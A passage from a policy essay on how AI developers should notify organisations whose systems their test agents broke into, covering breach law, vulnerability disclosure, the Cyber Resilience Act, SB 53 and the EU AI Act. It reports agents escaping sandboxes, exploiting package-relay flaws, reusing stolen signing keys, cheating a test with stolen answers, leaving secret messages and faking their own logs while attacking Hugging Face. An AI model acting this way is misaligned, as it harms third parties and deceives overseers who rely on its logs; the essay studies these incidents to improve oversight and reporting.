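The firm also has to do its own reporting. HSF Kramer advises victims of an agent to assume that several deadlines are running at once. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how a single incident at an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. Cameron adds that a victim may also need to tell insurers, clients and the police, possibly before anybody knows who the intruder was.

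Cameron compares this with an attack in November 2023 on CTS, a company that ran computer systems for a large part of the British legal sector. Reports at the time put the number of disrupted law firms at between 80 and 200. Some had notification duties of their own but could not carry them out, because they depended on CTS for the facts and CTS had not yet established them. Those firms at least knew they were CTS customers, whereas an organisation whose systems were entered during a test may not know that anything happened or which company to ask.

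Hugging Face had a milder version of this problem. When it announced the intrusion, it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached partners' or customers' data. Neither company knew yet that OpenAI had records directly relevant to that question.

A notice from the developer would also start the firm's own deadline for reporting the breach. European regulators treat a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and clear evidence from an outsider can be enough. If the evidence is weak, they allow a short investigation first. So if the developer sends the bicycle firm proof at ten on Monday morning that the agent read its customer records, the firm has until ten on Thursday to report, unless it can conclude that the customers are unlikely to be at risk.

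This makes it harder to see notice as a favour. Until Monday the firm had no report to make, and now it has 72 hours to make one and may have to pay a lawyer. But the default password was already putting its customers at risk before Monday. The burden on the firm is a reason for the developer to send a detailed notice. If the notice says only that an agent "may have accessed" the database, the firm has to reconstruct the event from a single line in its log. The developer can supply most of what the regulator will ask for by sending the number of records, the kinds of data in them and the location of every copy. Those details may even show that there is too little risk to report.

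### Objections, and notice in stages

Early notices may be wrong or incomplete. Anthropic's public account in July, for example, left out the deleted records. If a firm hears about deletions late, its backup system may already have overwritten the last good copy.

The usual reply is to give notice in stages, which breach law already allows. The EDPB (2025), the board of European data-protection regulators, advises organisations with limited information to send an initial notification within 72 hours and add to it as they investigate. A firm that reports a breach and later finds there was none can correct the record without penalty. A developer could also report in stages, telling the bicycle firm on the first day which account the agent had used and which passwords to change, and covering the customer records in a second message.

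Staged notice works well when early information is incomplete, but less well when it is wrong, because the recipient may already have acted on it. To reduce this risk, the developer can mark each statement as confirmed or provisional, so that "we have found no deletions so far" is not read as "nothing was deleted". It can also accept a duty to send corrections directly to the recipient. Updating a blog post is not enough, because the firm's owner has no reason to keep rereading it.

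A second objection is that organisations will ignore notices if they receive too many. The research model in Anthropic's third incident scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one. If the duty covered every contact, that run would have produced about 9,000 notices, nearly all of them about scans that led no further. Such scans are routine on the internet, and sending a notice about each would teach people to delete even a notice of an actual break-in.

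That is a good argument for a threshold, but a weaker one against notice of actual break-ins. Regulators and large platforms are the most likely to suffer from a flood of notices, because they deal with so many incidents. The bicycle firm may only ever receive one such message. It would have trouble believing it, because an unexpected email about a rogue AI in its database, with an urgent request to ring a number, looks like a scam.

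The most serious objection is that breach law concerns the loss of data, and agents have caused other kinds of trouble. AISI's agents set up fake accounts and argued with a volunteer software maintainer. OpenAI's agents used somebody's account to relay traffic. Much of this would fall outside California's law, and some of it outside the GDPR's definition of a breach. The word "breach" can also mislead, because a firm that receives a breach notice may feel obliged to warn its customers about data that the agent never opened.

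Copying breach law word for word would be a mistake. NIS2 shows that a reporting duty can work without referring to personal data, although NIS2 covers only organisations in certain sectors. A duty on developers could be triggered by what the agent did, such as entering an account, running code on someone else's machine or changing a setting. Any copying of personal data would be one more fact to report. The duty would keep breach law's requirement that processors pass on what they know and its permission to report in stages, since both suit the situation.

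### What a direct notice should contain

A useful notice lets the recipient find the agent's traces in its own records, undo the damage and decide whom else it must tell. The table uses invented details to show the information the bicycle firm would need.

| Item | In the bicycle firm's case | What the firm can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Times, with the time zone | Sunday, first login at 2.14, last query at 2.31, UTC | Find the entries in its logs and separate them from anyone else's |
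| Network addresses | The cloud address from which the agent connected | Search for other visits from the same address |
| Way in and accounts used | The database's administrator account, with its default password | Close the hole and check who else has used it |
| Passwords and keys obtained | One password, stored in the table of supplier settings | Change it and see what else it opens |
| Data read, copied, changed or deleted | 312 customer records read and copied, with names, emails and addresses; no deletions found so far | Assess the risk to customers, fill in a regulator's form and check its backups |
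| Files and changes left behind | None found so far | Look for leftovers itself before relying on that |
| Copies of the data | The evaluator's log store, which six named staff can open | Judge how exposed the customers are |
| Evidence kept | The full transcript and network logs | Ask for extracts and support a claim |
| Contact | A named engineer, reachable through the developer's public switchboard | Check that the message is genuine and ask questions |

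The notice should also explain that the intruder was an AI agent in a test and that nobody had instructed it to attack this firm. The firm will want to know whether to expect a ransom demand. An organisation covered by NIS2 also needs this information because it must indicate within a day whether it suspects malice.

The message should not contain the stolen password. The developer can identify it by naming the table where the agent found it, since the firm can look there and an eavesdropper can't. For the same reason, it is safer to call first and ask only for the right person than to email a description of an open database to a general inbox.

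Technical details are worth sending even to a firm that seems unlikely to understand them, because it can forward them to whoever looks after its computers. Anthropic set a partial precedent after Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the Python package registry. It gave the PyPI team the relevant indicators, which are traces that help a defender recognise the activity. These would have been just as useful to the people responsible for the 15 systems that ran the package.

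Keeping the evidence can conflict with protecting the customers. The firm may want the developer to delete everything immediately, and data-protection principles favour holding personal data no longer than necessary. But HSF Kramer urges victims to ensure that evidence of an agent's activity is preserved, because a victim who can identify the operator may be able to recover its losses, which it seldom can from an anonymous criminal. The sensible course is for the developer to store the transcript securely, limit who can open it, and offer the firm a copy before deleting the customer records from its own copy.

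## The case for following the practice of vulnerability disclosure

Notifying the bicycle firm protects only that firm. That may be enough if the agent got in with a default password. But if it used a previously unknown flaw in the database software, thousands of other companies might be running the same software, and most of them could not repair it themselves because the fix has to come from the maker. Security researchers used vulnerability disclosure to handle this situation long before AI agents existed, and AI developers already follow the practice for flaws they use their models to look for. It is an obvious candidate for flaws that their models find by accident in somebody else's system.

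### From private report to publication

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports the problem privately to the maker, which may be a large company or a few volunteers maintaining an open-source project. The report contains enough detail for the maker to reproduce the problem. The maker then writes and releases a fix and publishes an advisory, usually with a number from the international CVE catalogue, so that users know what to install. ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on the subject, mainly covers the maker's part, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories.

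When the maker doesn't reply, or one flaw affects dozens of products, a coordinator can track down the right people and get them to agree on a disclosure date. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, and many countries have a national team that does similar work.

Finders usually set a deadline and publish the flaw when it expires, even if there is no fix. A maker that can keep a flaw secret indefinitely has little reason to spend money on fixing it, and its users can't complain about a danger they don't know about. Publication tells attackers about the flaw, but they may also find it themselves while it is secret. CERT/CC has long used a default deadline of 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, states the deadline in its first message to the maker and has published the wording it uses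 (Project Zero, 2019).

AI is making these deadlines shorter. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which applied until November 2026, a maker had 90 days to release a fix. If it met the deadline, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users had time to install the fix. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that the team dropped the extra 30 days because attackers can now use language models to work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so withholding the details gives users a false sense of secrecy. Several people are also more likely to find the same flaw independently. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

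It is shortening the 90-day deadline in stages because makers warned that a sudden change would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also feared that some companies would stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

Both companies have written policies for flaws they find in other people's software. OpenAI adopted its first in June 2025, expecting the practice to become necessary as AI systems grew more capable (OpenAI, *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025). The September 2025 version keeps reports private by default and commits to no strict timetable for publication (OpenAI, *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, 2025). OpenAI may publish without the maker's consent in some circumstances, such as when the maker does not respond or attackers are already using the flaw. It may also take the matter to a coordinator or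 to CISA.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets firmer dates. For reports made from 1 January 2027, the company aims to publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45 days, or when a fix comes out, if that is sooner. It generally holds back the full technical details for 30 days after the fix. If a maker has not replied within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in a coordinator.

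| Policy | Usual time from report to publication | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Can be shorter |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 days, under Google's general policy |
| Anthropic | 90 days; from 1 January 2027, 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others | 7 days |
| OpenAI | No fixed time | No fixed time, but OpenAI may publish without consent |

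The companies set these targets for themselves and can miss them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledges that some serious flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and gives the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. The volume of reports probably makes deadlines harder to keep. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of them, about one in eight. Some of the reports were only days old, so the final proportion should be higher, but reporting a flaw privately clearly doesn't guarantee a quick repair.

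Neither policy deals with a system that an agent has already entered. Anthropic's covers closed-source software only where the company is authorised to do security research on it, and an agent that strays into an outside organisation's systems has no such authorisation. If the flaw is in open-source software, Anthropic would report it to the maintainers under the policy, but the policy has no step for telling the bicycle firm.

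OpenAI's policy is broader. It includes flaws found through the company's own use of "third-party software and systems", and it allows publication where that is essential to protect third parties. Read generously, it would cover a message to Hugging Face about weaknesses in its platform, but that message would still be a report about a flaw. Under the policy, such reports usually include the flaw's impact, the affected versions and the steps for reproducing it, which leaves out most of what a direct notice should contain. The policy also gives outsiders no right to rely on it.

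### OpenAI's reports to JFrog

JFrog makes Artifactory, the package relay through which OpenAI's agents escaped in July. OpenAI hosted its own copy, so the agents attacked the relay inside OpenAI's systems, not JFrog's. OpenAI was therefore in the same position as any customer that finds a flaw in a product it uses.

OpenAI made its first report on 6 July, the day after it discovered that agents had taken control of the relay. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes OpenAI's reporting as immediate. That is fair if the delay is measured from when OpenAI's responders understood what had happened, but less fair from the point of view of other customers. By then, agents had been using the flaw for ten days, and they had used another Artifactory flaw by 26 May.

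The report did not prevent the escape, because two days later agents got out through a separate flaw that neither company knew about. In its account of the incident, OpenAI dates only the first report. It describes the later ones together and says the two companies jointly reproduced the problems and checked the fixes. HSF Kramer, working from public statements up to 23 July, notes that the vendor had been informed of the flaw behind the escape, so OpenAI had reported it by then.

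On 27 July JFrog announced a fix for all its customers. It had already protected those who use its cloud service, and it told those who run their own copies to upgrade. JFrog published 13 Artifactory advisories that day, 25 more on 12 August and another five by the end of the month. Not all 43 should be credited to OpenAI's agents. *Before the Hugging Face Breach*, an article on the July advisories, found OpenAI researchers named as the reporters in at least three, and neither company had then confirmed which flaws the agents had used. OpenAI's technical report later identified one of the flaws by its CVE number. Agents had begun using it on 9 July, nearly five weeks before JFrog published the advisory on 12 August.

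JFrog also wrote that OpenAI was running a "fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's chronology, in which agents were still exploiting unknown flaws in Artifactory well after 8 July. At most, the system was fully patched against the flaws known by then.

The warning reached people who had nothing to do with the test. By 31 July the Dutch national cybersecurity centre (NCSC) had published an advisory on the Artifactory fixes, *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), which cited OpenAI's account of the incident. A Dutch company running its own copy of Artifactory could have learned from the advisory that it needed to upgrade, without knowing anything about AI evaluations.

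### Why a developer should use this route

The main attraction of vulnerability disclosure is that the reporting channel is already in place, as it was in the JFrog case. JFrog had a security team that knew what to do with a report of an unknown flaw, and OpenAI had a policy for sending one, so nobody had to decide in the middle of an emergency whether OpenAI owed JFrog anything. The practice also doesn't depend on fault, so a finder can report a flaw without first settling who is to blame for how it was found.

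Keeping the method secret until the flaw is fixed also protects the affected organisation. If a developer published exactly how its agent broke into the bicycle firm, any criminal could immediately try the same method on the firm. Coordinated disclosure normally keeps the method private while the maker works on a fix. OpenAI was able to tell the public about the July escape before JFrog released its fix because it described the relay only in general terms.

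The main reason to follow the practice of vulnerability disclosure is that it protects other users of the same software. Notifying one firm, or reporting confidentially to a data-protection regulator, cannot protect them unless somebody passes the information on. The flaw is also unlikely to stay secret just because the agent's developer keeps quiet. *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI's account of its work on two serious flaws in the web programming language PHP, reports that the security company Wiz found both independently. OpenAI, PHP's maintainers and companies including Cloudflare spent two months on the response, and prepared protections for websites before the flaws became public. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since turned this experience into a five-stage plan, under which the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

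HSF Kramer expects that telling the software maker will become one of the benchmarks for judging developers after incidents like this. It lists cooperation with the affected party as a separate benchmark, and the practice of vulnerability disclosure helps much less with that.

### When the break-in has already happened

A researcher who finds a flaw has usually harmed nobody, so the software's maker can respond by fixing it, and little is left to do once users have installed the fix. If an agent has already broken into a system, though, fixing the flaw may not undo the worst of the damage.

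OpenAI's own systems provide an example. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found signing keys that earlier agents had stolen and left in a readable part of the relay. They used the keys to make themselves administrators again. Patching the original flaw would not have cancelled those keys, because somebody has to know that a key has been stolen before they can replace it. Likewise, updating the database software would do nothing about the bicycle firm's second password. The firm has to investigate what the agent did as well as fix the flaw, and a technical description of the flaw will not help with the investigation.

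Many of the 2026 incidents involved no software flaw to report. In one, OpenAI's agents used an exposed credential to get into an outside account, where they stored data. They used the account for about five days, and OpenAI found no sign that they had otherwise affected the service behind it. No software maker could have fixed the problem, because the account's owner had to change the credential, and a policy for reporting flaws to makers would never have led anyone to contact the owner. The default password in the original bicycle example is a similar case, unless one blames the maker for shipping the database with it.

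When an intrusion involves a software flaw, the AI developer may need to send two notices. The bicycle firm needs the details of the intrusion, but it did not write its database. The database maker needs to know how the flaw works and which versions have it, and has no way of knowing that the firm was a victim. A single conversation with Hugging Face could cover everything, because it runs the platform that the agents attacked and wrote much of its software.

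The two notices can conflict. A full explanation to the firm would reveal an unfixed flaw to eleven people and whoever looks after their computers, and the maker may reasonably object. But the firm should not have to wait for the fix. Thirty days is a short time to repair complicated software, but a stolen password should not keep working for that long. Even the seven-day deadline for flaws under attack is more than twice the 72 hours the firm would have for its own report to a European regulator.

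The developer can avoid most of this problem by telling the firm what happened and how to protect itself, without explaining how the flaw works. On the first day, it can report that an agent got into the database, list what the agent took, and advise the firm to block outside connections until the maker releases an update. If the firm needs more detail to protect itself, its interest should usually come before the maker's preference for secrecy, because the firm has already suffered a break-in and the maker faces only the possibility of others.

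The deadlines used in vulnerability disclosure also suit break-ins poorly. In ordinary disclosure, the finder of a flaw threatens to publish it by a certain date so that the maker will act. If a developer told the bicycle firm to repair its database within 30 days or it would publicise the break-in, it would be pressuring the victim of an intrusion it had caused. After a break-in, the deadline should apply to the developer, because it has the information the firm is waiting for.

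One of Project Zero's newer practices would be worth copying. In July 2025 it began announcing, within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, which vendor received the report, which product it concerned and when the disclosure deadline would expire (Willis, 2025). The announcements gave no technical details. An AI developer could likewise publish the date on which it notified an organisation, without naming the organisation. Outsiders do not have that date for most of the 2026 incidents.

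### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has made some vulnerability reporting compulsory. Its Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning most hardware and software sold in the EU. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that the Act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. The online platform for filing reports was live by 14 September, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). JFrog's fixes in July and August came before these duties took effect.

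The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act fall on manufacturers and, to the extent they take part in development, on organisations that support open-source projects. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an "actively exploited" vulnerability, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains that the reports go to ENISA and to a national computer-emergency team, which shares them with its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale.

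An agent's use of a flaw during a test may well not count as active exploitation. The legal definition in Springlex (2026), an online copy of EU legislation, requires reliable evidence that "a malicious actor" has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. The bicycle firm gave no permission, but the evaluator meant it no harm, and it is unclear whether software can be a malicious actor.

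The Act's introductory recitals, in the copy at Springlex (2024), exclude flaws that people discover without malicious intent in good-faith testing "to promote the security or safety of the system owner and its users". The test does not fit that description either, because the evaluator was measuring a model's abilities and did not know the bicycle firm existed. The agent's break-in therefore falls between the criminal attack that the law covers and the helpful research that it leaves out. The better reading is that the manufacturer has no duty to report, because the definition requires malice and the recital does not change that. A regulator could argue that an agent which steals passwords is malicious enough, whatever its developer intended.

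The manufacturer may have to decide whether to report a break-in before it knows who the intruder was. Hugging Face needed at least four days to identify its intruder. If the developer keeps quiet, a manufacturer with good evidence of a break-in would be wise to assume a criminal was responsible, send the early warning within 24 hours, and correct it later. Oddly, a developer that promptly admits responsibility gives the manufacturer a reason not to report.

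The Act has a separate category for severe incidents that affect a product's security, and ENISA's description of it does not mention a malicious actor. If an agent got into the database maker's own systems and could have tampered with the software there, the maker might have to report the incident by the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, whatever the agent's developer intended.

Under Article 14(8), a manufacturer must also inform the users affected by an exploited flaw or a severe incident. This is the closest thing to a legal route for informing the bicycle firm of the break-in. But the database maker would first have to learn of it, and the duty to report does not apply to a developer whose agent has found a flaw in another company's product.

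## The case for reporting to a public authority

The Cyber Resilience Act puts its reporting duty on the maker of the software that an agent breaks into. Other laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU put a reporting duty on the company that trained the agent's model. These laws come closest to requiring a developer to tell anyone about a break-in, but they require it to report only to a public authority, and few of the 2026 incidents clearly qualify.

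### The American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

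An ordinary report needs only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, members of the public can use the same confidential portal as developers. The bicycle firm could therefore file a report itself if it knew what had happened.

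New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027 and shorten the deadline to 72 hours (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). In Illinois, reports will go to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, and the Illinois Senate Democrats describe a 24-hour deadline for some incidents. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), five days before the main intrusion at Hugging Face began, and none of the three legislatures had seen a case like it when they passed their laws.

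All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of the following:

- Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
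- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The break-in at the bicycle firm meets none of these tests. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below a billion dollars, and the agent hid nothing from the evaluator.

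### Whether the Hugging Face break-in qualified

Only the fourth category could cover the Hugging Face case. In July, Arnold and Llerena divided that category into three elements and found some doubt about each.

The first is deception. The agents had got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But they might just have been using every available means to solve the task, and the public did not know at the time whether they had tried to hide their actions.

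The second element concerns the setting, and the statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking on assigned targets, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company, so Arnold and Llerena thought this element was arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in reporting that the law expressly leaves out the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

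Arnold and Llerena considered the third element, increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities somewhat increase the damage it could do. This incident caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far short of 50 deaths.

More facts came out in August. METR's investigation found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

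Faking a log is much better evidence of deception than taking a forbidden route to an answer, because a developer relies on logs to see what its agents are doing. The first element is now probably met, if OpenAI's monitoring could have used the faked entries. The second element also looks stronger, because a test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit false records.

The third element is still open to argument, but it concerns what the deception demonstrates, which can be alarming even if it causes little damage. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk also includes mass harm from a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or from a model that evades its developer's control. Hundreds of agents joined an attack and tampered with their own records, which is fair evidence of both dangers. A regulator could still reply that the agents were trying to cheat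 on a test and that nothing they did made mass deaths more likely. The case for reporting was doubtful without the August facts, but on balance a cautious developer would report given those facts.

California's officials have not taken that view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR published its findings in late August. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it does not address the faked logs.

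No developer appears to have said publicly that it filed a California report about any of the 2026 testing incidents. A developer could have filed one without the public knowing, because the California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public-records law. At the August hearing the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. From 2027 Cal OES must send the state's lawmakers and governor an anonymised annual summary, which may at least show whether it received any reports.

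Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. But it also required reporting only if an incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have made much the same argument about the threshold.

### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. They must send relevant information about these incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the European AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

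The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines. These start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
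| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Signatories also promise updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta declined when the Code came out in July 2025, so it was bound only by the requirement to report "without undue delay".

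The Act's own definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers the same outcomes as the table except for cybersecurity breaches. That omission is the main problem in the Hugging Face case. Nobody died, and Hugging Face repaired its systems, so any disruption was reversible. It had to rebuild machines, but calling that "serious harm to property" is hard to justify. The most promising argument for treating the case as a serious incident is that data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. That argument would depend on whether the agents reached personal data and whether anyone breached a legal obligation as a result.

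Fischer and Presta note that the European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that OpenAI had to report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it did, but warn that future incidents may not have to be reported. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

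On the Act's wording alone, those who doubt that a company must report a cyberattack by its own model have the better case. But a company that has signed the Code is in a weaker position to argue this, because the Code gives it five days to report such an attack.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a French-language article from September, confirms that OpenAI did notify the AI Office of the Hugging Face hack. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before publication. If so, OpenAI was well within the five-day deadline, because it connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and published on 21 July. Anthropic identified its three cases by 24 July and published on 30 July, so it either met the deadline or narrowly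 missed it. It is unclear whether Anthropic's message was a formal incident report.

OpenAI did not file formal reports about two other cases. In one, its agents used a German wiki as a message board. In the other, independent researchers say, its agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI says the agents carried out harmless tasks and fetched public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious claim. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), an article about the wiki, reports that a Commission spokesman said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but he was presumably referring to the one about Hugging Face. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting its duty fairly narrowly.

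### What the laws leave out

None of these laws requires the developer to tell the affected organisation, or the authority to pass the information on. Under SB 53, Cal OES and the attorney general may send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but affected organisations are not on that list. Because of the public-records exemption, the bicycle firm could not get the report by requesting it either.

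Illinois and New York use the same template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the main additions in Illinois as independent audits, stronger whistleblower rules and a ban on local AI regulation. In Europe, the Code calls for developers to identify the victim or affected group in their reports. The AI Office might therefore have the name of a company that doesn't know about the break-in, but no obligation to notify it.

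SB 53 also leaves out evaluators. Its reporting duties fall on developers, so Irregular, AISI and the independent researcher whose agent entered WorkOS would not have had to report under it, however serious the incident. A developer would still have to report a qualifying incident involving its model in someone else's test, but only once it found out, and SB 53 does not require the evaluator to tell the developer.

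### What an authority can do with a report

An authority can compare reports from companies that may not be in contact with each other. A faulty set-up by the supplier Irregular led to break-ins by four developers' models, and the public learned of Google's case about seven weeks after Google did. If each developer had reported in late July, an official could have traced the cases to Irregular within days and asked whether it had other customers. The official could also have compared the victims' names, without publishing them, to see whether several models had attacked the same company. Discovering the break-ins earlier mattered most, but a reporting duty would not have achieved that, because the developers had not yet found them in their own records.

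Authorities can also insist on details that a company would rather keep private. METR and Redwood Research worked within limits that OpenAI set. According to Mission Local, they could examine only 18 days of activity, and agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident. An affected organisation would want somebody to check these matters.

The EU has started to use such powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office asked both companies for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Since August the office has been able to back its requests with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

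California's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He did so even though Cal OES had said that SB 53 did not require a report about the Hugging Face hack. An authority with investigative powers can evidently demand details of an incident that nobody had a duty to report. But it must first hear of the incident, so a reporting duty matters most for incidents that nobody has publicised.

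*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues more broadly that AI changes so quickly that early rules may be the wrong ones, while waiting leaves people exposed. It proposes letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving government the means to check it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) first outlined this approach. The approach depends on incidents being reported to the government, but SB 53 apparently didn't require a report of the summer's best-known incident.

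A reporting system also gives developers a place to report incidents. Fischer and Presta describe a case in which OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company waited a month to tell the Australian government and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A deadline and a named recipient would have addressed both the delay and the choice of inbox.

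Finally, an authority can warn other organisations, as the Dutch cybersecurity centre did about Artifactory. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have clear power to pass information to the public and to vulnerable companies. The bicycle firm would also be more likely to believe a call from a national agency than an email from an AI company.

### Proposals for better reporting laws

Arnold and Llerena mainly propose changing what triggers a report. Currently, a developer must decide whether an incident involved deception and increased catastrophic risk before it knows whether to report. They object that reporting is meant to help answer such questions. Under their proposal, a developer would report information likely to change what the government or public understands about the risks. That would include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking,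 and failures of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to trigger a report but would no longer be necessary.

The proposal would also extend reporting to models that the public cannot use yet, because developers usually have their most capable models before the public does and may run them with fewer safeguards. Agencies would get limited power to adjust the categories, so that they could stop collecting reports about a kind of event once they understood it well. The break-in at the bicycle firm would probably be reportable, since it exposed a failure of containment.

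In August, OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the request would extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defines these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face case and probably the bicycle firm's, but not AISI's fake GitHub accounts or the posts on the German wiki, neither of which involved confidential information. As Constantin reports it, the proposal doesn't include telling the third party.

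Academic proposals focus more on how a reporting system should work. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. It compares systems in other safety-critical industries and separates several choices: who reports and to whom, whether near misses count, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. From the bicycle firm's point of view, the state laws are weakest on the last of these.

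*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that public information is rarely enough to explain what went wrong in an incident involving an AI agent. It calls for developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and to give investigators access on request. These records would also contain most of the information needed for a good direct notice to the victim, so requiring developers to keep them for the regulator would help the victim too.

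The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, though bills have been proposed. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, describe one that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Evading oversight is a poor description of the 2026 incidents, because an agent that uses a connection somebody left open by mistake has not necessarily evaded anyone. The existing federal rule for listed companies fits no better, because it requires them to disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, and a break-in at an eleven-person bicycle business seldom would.

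A federal law could also reduce what California learns about incidents. SB 53 allows Cal OES to recognise federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own, even if they do not require any report to California. Developers could then comply with the state's reporting requirement by following the federal rules.

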